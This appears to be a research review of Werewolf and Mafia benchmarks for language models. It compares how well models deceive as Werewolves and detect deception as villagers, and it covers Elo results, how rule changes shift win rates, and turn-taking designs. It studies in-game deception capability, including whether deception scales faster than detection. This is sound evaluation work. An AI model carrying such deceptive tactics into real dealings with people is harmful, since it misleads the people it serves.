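Foaster built its benchmark on Werewolf Arena and gave each model separate ratings for playing as the Werewolves and as the Village team. Each pair of the seven models played ten games, for a total of 210. (The Decoder describes ten games per role, but the 210 games it reports match ten for each of the 21 pairs.) Each game has six players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Witch who can save one player and poison another, and two ordinary villagers.

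The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the gap between two players' ratings matters. GPT-5's overall rating of 1,492 is 231 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which gives GPT-5 an expected score of about 79% against it. The last two columns show how often the village exiled one of its own members while the model played the Werewolves.

| Model | Elo as Werewolves | Elo as Village team | Overall Elo | Villager exiled, day 1 | Villager exiled, day 2 |
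|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,508 | 1,476 | 1,492 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,163 | 1,360 | 1,261 | 60% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,103 | 1,273 | 1,188 | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,077 | 1,274 | 1,176 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,107 | 1,239 | 1,173 | 41% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,168 | 1,091 | 1,130 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1,030 | 980 | 14% | 0% |

The overall rating averages the two role ratings, so it doesn't show some large differences between roles. Kimi-K2 ranks second as the Werewolves and sixth as the Village team. Gemini 2.5 Pro is close behind Kimi-K2 in deceiving but 269 points ahead of it in detecting.

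Five of the seven models have a higher rating as the Village team than as the Werewolves, but this doesn't show that they are better at detecting than at deceiving. The Village ratings average 1,249 and the Werewolf ratings 1,151, and the rules alone could produce that gap by making the Village team's job easier. GPT-5 is 357 points above the Werewolf average and 227 above the Village average, which hints at a larger lead in deceiving. However, it lost only two of its 60 games, and two defeats are very little evidence for comparing its two roles.

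The exile figures should also be compared with chance. After a normal first night, two Werewolves and three others remain, so a random exile would remove a villager 60% of the time, or 67% if the Witch saved the victim. On the first day, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Werewolves did no better than chance. Those of the five models below it did worse, so villages playing against them found Werewolves more often than random exile would have. Only GPT-5 clearly steered villages towards the wrong player.

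According to The Decoder, the researchers attribute the drop on the second day to deception getting harder as information builds up. That is likely, but the second-day results also come from a different selection of games. When a village of five exiles an innocent player, the Werewolves usually win the following night. So in the games that continue, the village has more often already found one Werewolf, leaving the other without a partner to vote with. This makes GPT-5's steady 93% more impressive, though probably fewer of its games lasted to a second day.

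In all 210 games, one model played the Werewolves and a different model played the Village. If the difference in style between the two models gave the Werewolves away, it would help every Village team, and there are no self-play games to compare against that could reveal this. The games also don't show whether a GPT-5 village could catch GPT-5 Werewolves.

### How Game Arena credits each role

*Game Arena* has by far the largest sample, with 31,472 games among eight models. It uses the same eight roles as Werewolf Arena, but its discussion protocol and voting rules differ. Teams can mix models, so a Seer often has to convince villagers that run on other models, and a model's style no longer identifies its team. This removes much of the ambiguity in the 2024 Seer results.

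The researchers start with each model's win rate in each role. Because teammates change from game to game, luck in partners should largely even out. A simple average of the win rates would give too much weight to roles in which all models do about equally well, so the researchers imagine a contest in which two players each choose a model and an examiner chooses a role for comparing them.

Suppose one model wins 60% of its games as the Seer and another wins 45%. The player who chose the better model gains 15 points and the other player loses 15. The examiner also gains 15, because its reward is the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead. If both models win 55% of their games as the Doctor, the examiner gains nothing from testing that role, so it has a reason to test them as Seers instead.

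The solution to this contest, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, is a lottery over combinations of two models and a role. Neither the players nor the examiner could gain by departing from it. Many such lotteries can exist, and the researchers pick the most evenly spread one so that the result doesn't depend on a single role. They also give less weight to gaps that could be noise. A model's rating is its average lead across the opponents and roles that the lottery draws, and a role's contribution is the part of the rating that comes from that role.

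| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

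Gemini 3 Pro's interval is just above Gemini 3 Flash's, without overlapping it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are too close to separate, as are the two Grok models. An Elo rating and two voting methods rank the eight models in the same order.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the Seer, which the researchers take as a sign that these models struggle to share private information without attracting suspicion. That is plausible, but a Seer can also lose by investigating the wrong players or dying before it speaks. GPT-5 mini had negative contributions in every role. According to the researchers, both Gemini models had positive contributions on both teams, although Flash's overall rating is slightly below zero.

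In a second analysis, the researchers estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in a given role. Switching to Gemini 3 Pro raised the estimated win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced, so one model can lead at both deceiving and detecting. For the middling models, the effect depended more on the role. The printed formula has the opposite sign from the explanation beside it, and this summary follows the explanation.

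The researchers also tried to measure detection directly, with little success. A score for how precisely players identified others' roles was about 0.65 for every model, and a score for successful voting was close to 1. They explain that capable models settle on a common target during the debate, so that nobody reveals private knowledge by voting differently. Because a player may know who a Werewolf is and still vote with the group, votes are a poor guide to what players have worked out. This is an argument for asking them privately, as in *WOLF*.

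### Whether models lie better than they detect lies

These studies agree that a model's skill at deceiving can differ from its skill at detecting deception. *Carrot-Parsnip*, a blog post about a much simpler game in which players try to find one hidden impostor, adds some evidence that models much better at detecting deception are not necessarily much better at deceiving. Its author concludes that developers might be able to build models that are relatively stronger at detection.

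Individual models ranked differently across the studies. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective in Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia, near the middle of Foaster's ratings and last in *Game Arena*. The Mini-Mafia detective tells one villager a fact it knows for certain, which is much easier than playing a full game. The opponents also differed, so a good detecting score in one game may not carry over to another.

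It is harder to tell whether models in general lie better than they detect lies, because the two skills have no common scale. A Village win rate of 50% means that the skills balance under one set of rules, and a small change to the rules can shift that rate even if the models stay the same. *WOLF* reports how often models lie and how accurately they judge, but these two numbers can't be meaningfully compared.

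*WOLF* starts from the hypothesis that "deception scales more quickly than detection" as models improve. This is easier to test, because we can use self-play. In the table for Ash and Birch, the two self-play cells differ by Ash's lead in detecting minus its lead in deceiving. If Ash were the newer version of Birch, a lower Village win rate in Ash's self-play than in Birch's would mean that deceiving had improved more than detecting.

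The available figures weakly suggest the opposite. In 2024, the Village won between 10 and 15 of 25 games with each of the five models that had balanced self-play, compared with a 70.75% win rate for Fauchard and colleagues' newer models. But 15 wins in 25 would not be surprising even at the higher rate, and the two groups differed in their code and in which games they counted.

Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for a more complex deduction game, includes some later models. Two models play mirrored games, so each plays once on the good side and once on the evil side, which has to deceive.

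| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 1,699 ± 57 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,697 ± 70 | 77% | 48% |

The ratings are too close to rank these four, but GPT-5.5 did about as well as the older GPT-5.2 on the good side and worse on the evil side. This doesn't fit the idea that each new model improves more at lying than at catching liars, but it is only one pair of models, and their settings may have differed.

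A proper test would run older and newer models in self-play with the same code and rules. It would need about 390 games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in the Village team's win rate.

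## How rules on speaking order and ties move the results

Changing the rules can affect a win rate as much as changing the model, and *Game Arena* has the clearest figures on this. While choosing the rules for their tournament, its researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play both teams under four sets of rules, with 500 games for each set. All the games used the same eight roles as Werewolf Arena.

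| | Standard | No self-protection | Fixed order | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker and first voter | Random | Random | Always the same order | Rotates daily |
| Tied vote | Random exile | Random exile | Nobody leaves | Nobody leaves |
| Doctor may protect itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player twice running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Village team's win rate (95% interval) | 73.4% ± 3.9 | 72.4% ± 3.9 | 60.6% ± 4.3 | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

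With the same model in every seat, the Village team's win rate was 16.7 percentage points lower under the balanced rules than under the standard rules. The best and worst models in the paper's ranking are only about 7 points apart, though each rating is for a single player and a rule change affects all eight.

None of the four sets matches Werewolf Arena's rules. In Game Arena, players speak in a fixed order and vote one after another. The player with the most votes leaves, and the moderator then reveals that player's role.

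### The strategy that the new rules were meant to break

In pilot games under the standard rules, the Village team had a strategy the Werewolves could hardly counter. Hayley, the Seer, announces her role on the first day. Jacob, the Doctor, stays hidden and protects her every night. If the Werewolves attack her, nobody dies, and the next morning she reports the result of another investigation.

If nobody leaves the game, Hayley has a 52% chance of finding at least one Werewolf by investigating two players, and an 86% chance by investigating four. When the village exiles someone she has accused, the moderator's announcement confirms that she was right. The Werewolves can try to get her exiled first or look for Jacob. On the second night, he is one of three or four possible victims besides Hayley, so a random guess will probably miss him.

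Stopping Jacob from protecting himself hardly interferes with this plan, because he protects Hayley anyway. The win rate fell by only one point, well within sampling error. A ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row is much more damaging. Jacob can protect Hayley on the second night but must leave her unprotected on the third, when she has reported only two results.

However, the researchers introduced that ban only in the balanced rules, where the win rate fell by a further 3.9 points. The largest drop, 11.8 points, came one step earlier, when the Seer and Doctor could still use their full strategy.

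### Dividing up the drop

The 11.8-point drop is too large to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. The interval for the final 3.9-point drop runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 10, so that step may have made no difference.

The name "Fixed Order" suggests a cause for the large drop, but the researchers changed the speaking order, the voting order and the rule on ties all at once. Some algebra shows which explanations remain possible. Let *F* be the number of points the Village team loses when the order of speaking and voting becomes fixed, *T* the loss when ties stop removing anyone, and *B* the loss from the ban on repeated protection. Suppose that these effects simply add up. Suppose also that a random start and a rotating start are equally good for the village, since both give every seat the opening turn about equally often over many games. Then

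F + T = 11.8

B − F = 3.9

These two equations can't determine three unknowns, so quite different accounts fit the same results.

| Fixed order (*F*) | No exile on ties (*T*) | Ban on repeated protection (*B*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 11.8 | 0 | 15.7 |

If the fixed order caused the entire drop, then rotating it must have reversed the drop, and the ban on repeated protection must have lowered the village's result by almost 16 points. That is possible, since the researchers aimed the ban at the village's best strategy. But it is hard to see why a fixed order would favour the Werewolves so strongly, because the program assigns roles at random and a Werewolf is no more likely than anyone else to get a good place in the order.

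The tie rule is a more likely cause. Suppose two Werewolves and three other players remain, and the vote ends in a tie between Dan, a Werewolf, and Hayley. Under the standard rules, Dan leaves half the time. If a tie instead removes nobody, the Werewolves kill again that night and win, unless the Doctor protects the player they target.

Even so, ties would have to be common to explain the whole drop. A random draw between a Werewolf and a Village player raises the village's chance of winning by at most 50 percentage points, so such ties would have to decide about 24% of games (11.8 / 50). That seems high, because the researchers found that capable models usually agree on a target during the debate, although they observed this in the tournament, where different models played together under the balanced rules.

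The value of a Werewolf's place in the voting order may depend on the tie rule. Suppose seven players are alive, three have voted for Dan, two for Hayley and one for somebody else, and Paul, Dan's fellow Werewolf, votes last. If Paul can see the earlier votes, he can vote for Hayley and force a tie. This saves Dan if ties remove nobody, but only half the time if the program picks one of the tied players at random.

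No step in the published comparison changes only the speaking order. Another 500 games with a random start and no exile on ties would largely separate the effect of speaking order from that of the tie rule, because they would differ from the "No self-protection" games only in the tie rule. None of the four rule sets lets players choose when to speak, so the comparison can't show how bidding affects the results.

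### Why Game Arena uses a set order

Unlike in Werewolf Arena, players in this later Google benchmark speak in a fixed order. Each survivor speaks once per cycle, for at most two cycles, and the order rotates from day to day. According to the paper, the cycles are meant to equalize participation and structure the debate, and the rotation is meant to remove "positional bias".

With seven players alive, two speaking cycles let everyone speak twice, for a total of 14 statements compared with eight in Werewolf Arena. Anyone accused in the first cycle can answer in the second. Rotating the speaking order is a less complete remedy. It spreads the good and bad positions over many games, but each day somebody still speaks last, and nobody can answer them before the vote.

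Game Arena's design lets researchers change the discussion protocol. The paper gives circular and parallel discussion as examples, and the open-source code also contains a function for daytime bids. At least one published game seems to depart from the announced order, with one model missing its turns on the third day. Bidding could explain this, but so could a technical fault, because a player forfeits its turn when the program repeatedly fails to read its reply.

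### What speaking position does to votes

Some evidence on speaking position comes from versions of the game with an elected sheriff. In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) used a seven-player version to study opinion leadership. The sheriff decides whether the neighbour on its left or its right speaks first, then sums up and recommends a vote after everyone has spoken. Du and Zhang concluded that few models could lead opinion in this way.

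Their agents judge how reliable the other players are twice a day, once before speaking and again before voting. Early speakers have heard less of the debate than late ones, but everyone has heard all of it by the time they vote, so late speakers don't vote with better information. If speaking late is an advantage, it must come from being able to answer others, having the most recent statement in the record, or leaving nobody time to object.

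*WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the sheriff more power. The sheriff speaks first, sets the speaking order for the others and has 1.5 votes. After a first vote, the sheriff names a player to exile and calls for a second vote. In eight-player games between DeepSeek-V3, Doubao and GPT-4o-mini, players switched to the sheriff's choice in at most 5.8% of votes. When the agents could consult stored experience from earlier games, the highest figure rose to 20%, for Werewolf sheriffs played by Doubao.

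Those percentages suggest that the last speaker rarely changes a language model's vote, even when that speaker is an elected leader. But they count only players who changed their minds, so they leave out anyone the sheriff had already persuaded with its opening speech. Xia and colleagues also ran just ten games per configuration. And because the sheriff also holds an office and has a heavier vote, the experiment can't show what an ordinary player gains by speaking last.

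Researchers could get a much cleaner answer from Game Arena's published records, without running any new games. The program assigns roles at random, so chance determines whether the Seer speaks first or last on the first day. Researchers could compare how often the village exiles a Werewolf in each case. If Seers survive the first night about as often as they would under random attacks, the Seer would speak in each of the seven positions in roughly 3,900 games of a 31,472-game tournament. The margin of error on the difference between first and last would be only about 2 percentage points.

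### What bidding should change

Bidding distributes turns much less evenly than a set order. Suppose seven players are equally eager to speak, so each turn is assigned at random. The chance that a particular player never speaks in eight turns is (6/7)⁸, or 29%, and on average two of the seven stay silent all day. If the program prevents anyone from speaking twice in a row, the chance is still 24%. In a fixed-order discussion of the same length, everyone speaks once and the first speaker gets a second turn.

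This matters most for a Seer. A Seer with urgent news can bid high, so its chance of being shut out is lower than 29%, but it has to recognise when to speak. In a set order, a Seer with poor judgement still gets its turn. Bidding should therefore widen the gap between models that are good and bad at judging when to speak.

The right of reply changes too. Assume that each statement accuses one of the other six players at random. In a set order with eight turns, the accused always gets a later turn if the accusation comes in one of the first two statements. For the next five statements, the chance falls from 5/6 to 1/6, and after the last statement it is zero. The average is

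(1 + 1 + 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 0) / 8 ≈ 56%.

Under bidding, an accused player who always outbids the others can answer every accusation except one in the last turn.

| Discussion protocol, seven players | Accused speaks next | Accused speaks again that day |
|---|---|---|
| Set order, eight turns | 15% | 56% |
| Set order, two full cycles | 15% | 75% |
| Bidding, eight turns | 88% | 88% |

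The bidding figures are upper limits, since in 2024 the models bid 4 only about 40% of the time after being mentioned. Still, in a short set order, more than two in five accusations would go unanswered before the vote. A Seer who speaks late could accuse a Werewolf who has already had its turn, while one who speaks early would face a denial. The Seer's seat should therefore affect how often the village believes a true accusation much more in a set order than under bidding.

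A game can let accused players reply without using bids. In Foaster's benchmark, each day's debate has three phases. In each phase, every player may speak once, choosing to defend itself, attack someone or offer an analysis. Defenders speak first, then attackers, then analysts, so an accused player can reply early but can't dominate the debate.

AIWolfDial, a contest for Werewolf agents, also lets players pass. They can reply "Skip" to miss a turn or "Over" to stop talking for the day, so they can stay silent even when the speaking order is set. Where the rules force everyone to speak, a Werewolf can't avoid attention by staying quiet, and a Villager with nothing to report may look guilty for offering vague filler.

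It is less clear whether models would use this freedom. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, simulated online discussions and found that language models tended to take part rather than abstain. Models acting as facilitators, whose job was to improve a discussion when needed, kept intervening even when there was no need. Yet most players in Werewolf Arena's 2024 games bid 0 at the start of the day. A labelled scale that presents listening as an acceptable answer may make restraint easier than a plain choice between speaking and silence, but this is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed.

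Under bidding, the number of turns a player takes can be a clue to their role. If talking more helped expose GPT-4's Werewolves in 2024, a set order should have made them harder to spot by evening out the number of turns. The effect may be small with newer models, since Fauchard and colleagues found no consistent link between how often players spoke and what goal they pursued. Even with a set order, a player's long statements can still stand out unless the rules also limit the length of each statement, as AIWolfDial's do.

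### An experiment on the discussion protocol alone

To measure the effect of bidding, researchers would run two groups of games, one with bidding and one with a set speaking order. Both groups would have the same models in the same roles, the same prompts and number of turns, and a simultaneous vote decided by strict majority.

A third group, in which the program draws every speaker at random, would help explain any difference between bidding and the set order. Like bidding, random draws leave some players silent and let others speak repeatedly, but the players don't choose when to speak. If bidding and random draws gave similar results, any gap between them and the set order would probably come from uneven turns. If bidding gave different results from both, the players' choice of when to speak would matter.

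The number of games needed depends on the smallest difference in win rate worth detecting. The figures below assume win rates near 50%, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Testing three protocols against each other involves three comparisons, so each needs a stricter threshold and more games.

| Difference in win rate | Two protocols: games each (total) | Three protocols: games each (total) |
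|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 (780) | 520 (1,560) |
| 5 points | 1,570 (3,140) | 2,090 (6,270) |

One way to save some of this effort comes from Game Arena's poker matches, where the models played each series of shuffled hands twice, swapping seats and cards in between, to reduce the role of luck. In Werewolf, every protocol could start from the same roles, seats and first-night actions. This would probably help only modestly, since the games would diverge once the players began to talk. Synthetic votes would help more, because they show whether a protocol brings the Village team closer to voting out a Werewolf during the day, even in games the team goes on to lose.

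Self-play with one model would be enough to show whether the protocol changes the balance between the teams. Testing whether it changes the ranking of models would take at least two models, each playing the Village team against the same Werewolves under both bidding and a set order. Detecting a 10-point change in one model's lead over the other would take about 785 games for each of the four combinations of model and protocol, or 3,140 in all. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 12,560 games in all, which is still less than half the number in Game Arena's tournament.

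## Other ways for agents to decide when to speak

*Beyond What to Say* criticises Werewolf Arena's bids because each is a single number that an agent chooses without considering any particular statement. This is slightly too harsh, since both Werewolves in the debate with Ginger and Jackson already meant to defend Ginger when they bid 4. But a model writes its statement only after winning the turn, so it bids without a draft.

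Players in Werewolf Arena bid before they draft what they will say, which matters when a player could say several different things. Hayley, the Seer, might reveal that Dan is a Werewolf or ask him an awkward question. The reveal may deserve a much higher priority, but she makes one bid for both. She also can't discover that her best sentence contradicts something she said yesterday until she has won the turn to speak. Researchers can't see what an outbid player would have said, because the log contains its bid but no draft.

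Bids have practical advantages. A first-day debate among seven survivors takes only 64 requests to the models, 56 for bids and eight for statements. The players all use the same scale, so the program can compare their bids directly. The debate also pauses while the players decide, so a slow model doesn't miss its chance to bid.

### A scheduler in a live chat

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent that plays Mafia with people in a group chat where anyone can write at any moment, instead of taking turns. The agent uses a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. First, a scheduler prompt gives the model the chat so far, with the time of each message, and instructs it to choose between waiting and sending something. If the model chooses to wait, the program soon prompts it again. If it chooses to send, it gets a generator prompt and writes a short message,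 which the program delays by one second per word to imitate typing.

The scheduler prompt depends on how the agent's share of the messages compares with an equal share, which is 1/*n* for *n* active players. If the agent is below that share, the prompt encourages it to be as talkative as the others. If it is above, the prompt tells it to let the others have their turn.

One of the paper's sample prompts shows a weakness of this rule. The agent, playing a Mafia member called Jackie, has sent two of the first eleven messages in a chat with at least seven players. In one it wrote, "i dont know yet what my thoughts are". Another player, Morgan, then asks whether Jackie is still thinking when the game has only just started. Jackie's share of the messages is now 2/11, or 18%, which is above 1/7, or 14%, so the agent is prompted to hold back just after someone has questioned it, though it can still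 choose to reply. The exchange also illustrates the criticism in *Beyond What to Say*, because the agent had decided to speak before it had anything to say.

The researchers ran 21 games with a total of 64 people and one agent in each game. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one.

| Average | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per player per day | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| Words per message | 4.19 | 10.67 |
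| Repeated messages per game | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The gaps between the agent's messages also resembled those between people's, and the agent won about as often as people in either role. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that it decides when to speak much as people do. The similar message counts are weak support for this, because the scheduler prompt pushes the agent towards an equal share of the messages. A much simpler agent that spoke once every *n* messages might have matched people's counts too, and the researchers suggest that comparison for future work.

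After each game, 59.6% of people's guesses correctly identified the agent. Random guessing among the other players would be right about 15% of the time, since an average game had just under eight players, yet the researchers present the result as a sign that people struggled. The agent's wording probably gave it away more than its timing did. A simple classifier separated its messages from people's almost perfectly, and once people knew which player was the agent, they rated its timing at 3.19 out of 5 and its likeness to a human at 2.63.

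The group most often voted out the player who had talked the most that day. The researchers take this as a reason for an agent to avoid talking far more or far less than others, but players under suspicion also write more to defend themselves.

The typing delay can also make the agent's messages out of date. If seven players each send 4.5 messages in a two-minute day, as in the sample prompts, a new message arrives about every four seconds. An eleven-word message from the agent then appears after two or three others that it doesn't take into account.

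### Thinking of something to say first

Eckhaus and colleagues suggest reversing the two stages, so that an agent drafts a message and then decides whether to send it. Inner Thoughts, a framework for ordinary conversation, already did something similar.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether a model could predict the next speaker from the conversation alone. GPT-4o named the right person about 70% of the time when a message addressed someone, but only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing, when anyone could reply. In the chat logs used for the test, 95% of messages were open to anyone.

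Inner Thoughts draws on a study in which 24 people chatted in groups of three, then went back over each conversation and explained why they had spoken or kept quiet. They most often mentioned whether a thought was relevant to them or to the topic, but also gaps in what the group knew, urgency, and leaving room for quieter members. The researchers concluded that the decision to speak depends largely on thoughts that the transcript doesn't contain. Inner Thoughts prompts a model to weigh the considerations participants mentioned for each of its own ideas.

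*Beyond What to Say* adapts the framework to a five-player version of Werewolf, in which the agent goes through five steps:

1. A trigger starts the process. Either a new message arrives or nobody has spoken for ten seconds.
2. The program retrieves the three stored items most relevant to the latest message, from among strategy notes and the agent's earlier thoughts.
3. The model produces one quick reaction and three more considered ideas. Each idea is a plan for a statement, such as "ask Mio why she trusts the Seer", and the wording comes later.
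4. The model scores each idea from 1.0 to 5.0 for how much the agent would want to express it now. It considers whether the idea is relevant, natural and timely, and whether it would provide useful information, help the agent's team or expose the agent.
5. The model judges whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it always speaks, using its best idea. If the turn is open to anyone, it speaks when a considered idea scores at least 4.0. If someone else should reply, it interrupts only with an idea that scores at least 4.3.

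If no considered idea reaches the threshold, the program may still, at random, let an agent say its quick reaction, so that the agents don't all fall silent.

The retrieval step ranks each stored item *x* against the latest message *u* with the formula

relevance = max(sim(*x*, *u*), sim(*x*, *u*′)) × *w* × λᵃ.

Here sim measures similarity in meaning, *u*′ is the model's paraphrase of the message, *w* is a weight set by hand, and *a* is the item's age. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which lowers an item's relevance by about 40% after ten steps. For an earlier thought, the Werewolf version compares the new message with the one that prompted the thought, so a new accusation can bring back the agent's reaction to an earlier one.

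Fixed rules determine some of the agent's timing instead. The Seer must report its result at the start of each day, so it doesn't choose when to reveal what it knows, which is probably the most important timing decision in the game. Every agent also saves its last statement of the day to announce its vote.

### One decision from the log

A published excerpt follows George, a Werewolf, on the second day, when only two Villagers, Shion and Mio, remain with him. The day before, Mei claimed to be the Seer and accused George of being a Werewolf, but the group voted her out. Mio had voted to eliminate George.

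Ten seconds of silence trigger George's agent. It considers asking Mio to explain again why she believed Mei, which scores 4.4, and asking her what the night's attack implies about Mei's claim, which scores 4.0. Its quick reaction, that the discussion has stalled, also scores 4.0. The agent chooses the first idea, whose score is high enough for an open turn and would even have been high enough to interrupt someone.

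Shion asks George why he thinks Mei was lying and whom he will vote for. George's statement appears 0.2 seconds later but doesn't answer the question, because the agent had already started writing it. Mio then asks George a similar question. The agent recognises that she has addressed him, so this time it must speak. It retrieves an earlier plan from memory, which was to make Mei name one decisive piece of evidence. Mei is no longer in the game, so the agent adapts the plan and has George argue that her accusation would be weak if it rested on a single statement. That idea scored 4.2, which is high enough for an open turn but too low to interrupt.

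In this example, a researcher can see the ideas that George rejected as well as the one he used, which bids don't show. Most of these scores are close to 4, so a model that rated its ideas 0.3 points lower would stay silent much more often. Differences in how models use a scale are therefore a problem here as well as in bidding. George still hadn't named the player he would vote for, so both Villagers asked him again.

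### What the raters thought

To test the system, the researchers generated 60 games in Japanese, each played entirely by one kind of agent. In half the games, the agents used the full system. In the other half, they used a simpler version that kept only the judgment about whose turn it was. These simpler agents always replied when addressed, never interrupted, and spoke 30% of the time on an open turn. Ten people each watched three games of each kind, replayed as a live chat, and rated the dialogue from 1 to 7.

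| Average rating | Full system | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled human conversation | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Engagement | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Timing of speech and silence | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Initiative | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Adaptability | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The full system had the higher average on all six scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest *p*-value was 0.121, for engagement). The six scales also aren't independent evidence, because someone who enjoys a game will probably rate it higher on most of them. When asked which set of games seemed more natural and human-like, four people preferred the simpler system, three preferred the full one and three saw no difference. Only seven people expressed a preference, so even a 6–1 split would not have been significant.

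The original Inner Thoughts did much better in its own test. Ten people compared simulated casual chats and preferred it 82% of the time, with significant gains on all seven scales. However, it was compared with an agent that predicted the next speaker, a method the researchers had already found to work poorly when anyone could reply. The tests Liu and colleagues reported also appear to treat the 50 ratings of each system as independent, although each person supplied five of them. *Beyond What to Say* first averaged each person's ratings, which is more cautious and leaves only ten pairs of numbers to compare.

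The most common complaint about the full system in Werewolf was that players left questions unanswered, even when a reply could have cleared them of suspicion. The researchers think slow replies are the likely cause, because the full system makes five requests to a model for each trigger and the simpler one makes two. Slowness would matter less in Werewolf Arena, where the debate waits for every player, but the extra requests would still cost money. If each of seven players made four requests to decide whether to speak before each of eight statements, a day's debate would take 7 × 8 × 4 + 8 = 232 requests, compared with 64 under bidding.

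The test can't show whether better timing caused the higher ratings. Agents that compare several ideas may also say better things, and some raters praised the full system for its well-reasoned arguments. In a fairer comparison, both groups of agents would generate and score ideas the same way, but one would speak when a score reached the threshold and the other would speak equally often at random moments. Raters also judged the dialogue rather than how well the agents played, so the ratings don't show whether the system would win more games.

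### Four statements a day

The researchers built their agent for the 2026 AIWolfDial contest, which had two tracks. In the Turn-Based Track, the server prompts each surviving agent to speak once per turn, in random order. In the Anytime Utterance Track, agents receive messages in real time and can speak at any point during a ten-minute discussion, up to four times a day. That track uses only the five-player game, with two Villagers, a Seer, a Werewolf and a "Possessed", a human without special powers who wins with the Werewolf.

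The limit gives speaking a cost that bids in Werewolf Arena lack, because a contestant who speaks now has one statement fewer for later. Suppose a player has one statement left, and the value of speaking at each opportunity is a random number between 0 and 1. At the last opportunity, it should speak whatever the value. With one more opportunity to come, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, so it should speak now only if the value is higher than that. In general, if waiting is worth *c*, adding another opportunity raises its worth to

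(1 + *c*²) / 2.

The player should therefore lower its threshold as the vote approaches, from about 0.70 with three opportunities still to come to about 0.63 with two and 0.5 with one. In *Beyond What to Say*, the thresholds stay at 4.0 and 4.3 however many statements the agent has left, although the model can consider how close the vote is when it scores an idea.

Each player also has its own allowance of statements, so two players who keep accusing each other use up only their own. In Werewolf Arena, they could take all the group's turns.

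A personal allowance creates a different weakness, because opponents could use up an agent's statements by questioning it. If an agent always answers when addressed and saves the last of its four statements for the vote, an opponent could ask it three questions and then accuse it when it could no longer reply. Two questions would be enough against a Seer that had already used a statement to report its result. Asking questions also uses up the opponent's statements, but several players could share the questioning.

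### Willingness to speak and training for silence

In *Beyond What to Say*, an agent speaks or stays silent based on its own score, which isn't compared with other agents' scores. In *Think-Before-Speak*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) again use a central program to pick one speaker, but they give it more information. They simulated town hall meetings about a requirement to install solar panels. At each step, every agent privately records its current opinion, how strongly others contradict it, how much support its view seems to have, how risky speaking seems, whether it wants to speak and how many seconds it estimates it would need to prepare a reply. The program picks the agent with the shortest estimate, which only then writes its statement.

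The program uses the model's estimate of its thinking time, which avoids rewarding the fastest servers. But a shorter estimate works like a higher bid, and there is no penalty for giving one. In a competitive game, an agent that wanted to speak could always claim to need no time.

In the records, agents were more likely to want to speak when they felt more discomfort with disagreement, and less likely when they felt more social pressure. When agents spoke in a set order, an increase of 0.1 in discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 4.3 times the odds of wanting to speak, and the same increase in social pressure with about a quarter of the odds. When agents could volunteer, the odds roughly doubled and halved instead. Among agents that already wanted to speak, these feelings had little to do with who got to speak, which depended mainly on the rules for allocating turns.

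These links may partly reflect a model keeping its answers consistent, since it records its feelings together with its wish to speak. They would be a problem for the Village team if they carried over to Werewolf. A Seer who accuses a popular player faces the kind of hostile opinion that made these agents less willing to speak, just when its team most needs to hear from it.

Researchers can also train a model to judge when to speak. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) aimed to build an assistant that joins group conversations only when it has something useful to add. They used language models to write 16,000 conversations among two to six people and an assistant, which yielded 216,799 examples. Each example contains the last eight messages and a label for whether the assistant should speak or stay silent. In 86% of the cases where the assistant should speak, nobody had addressed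 it.

Models trained to imitate these labels stayed silent at about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Further training with rewards that weighted missed contributions and unwanted interruptions differently reduced this share to about 20%. An earlier dataset, *Speak or Stay Silent*, used real conversations instead, including meetings and dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

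The labels would not transfer easily to Werewolf. *When2Speak* labels a moment as right for speaking if the model that wrote the conversation had the assistant speak then, usually to correct a mistake, supply a fact or draw ideas together. But a Werewolf may benefit from leaving a mistake uncorrected. After the same eight messages, the Seer might need to speak and the Werewolf to stay silent, so the labels would have to depend on the player's role.

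### The designs compared

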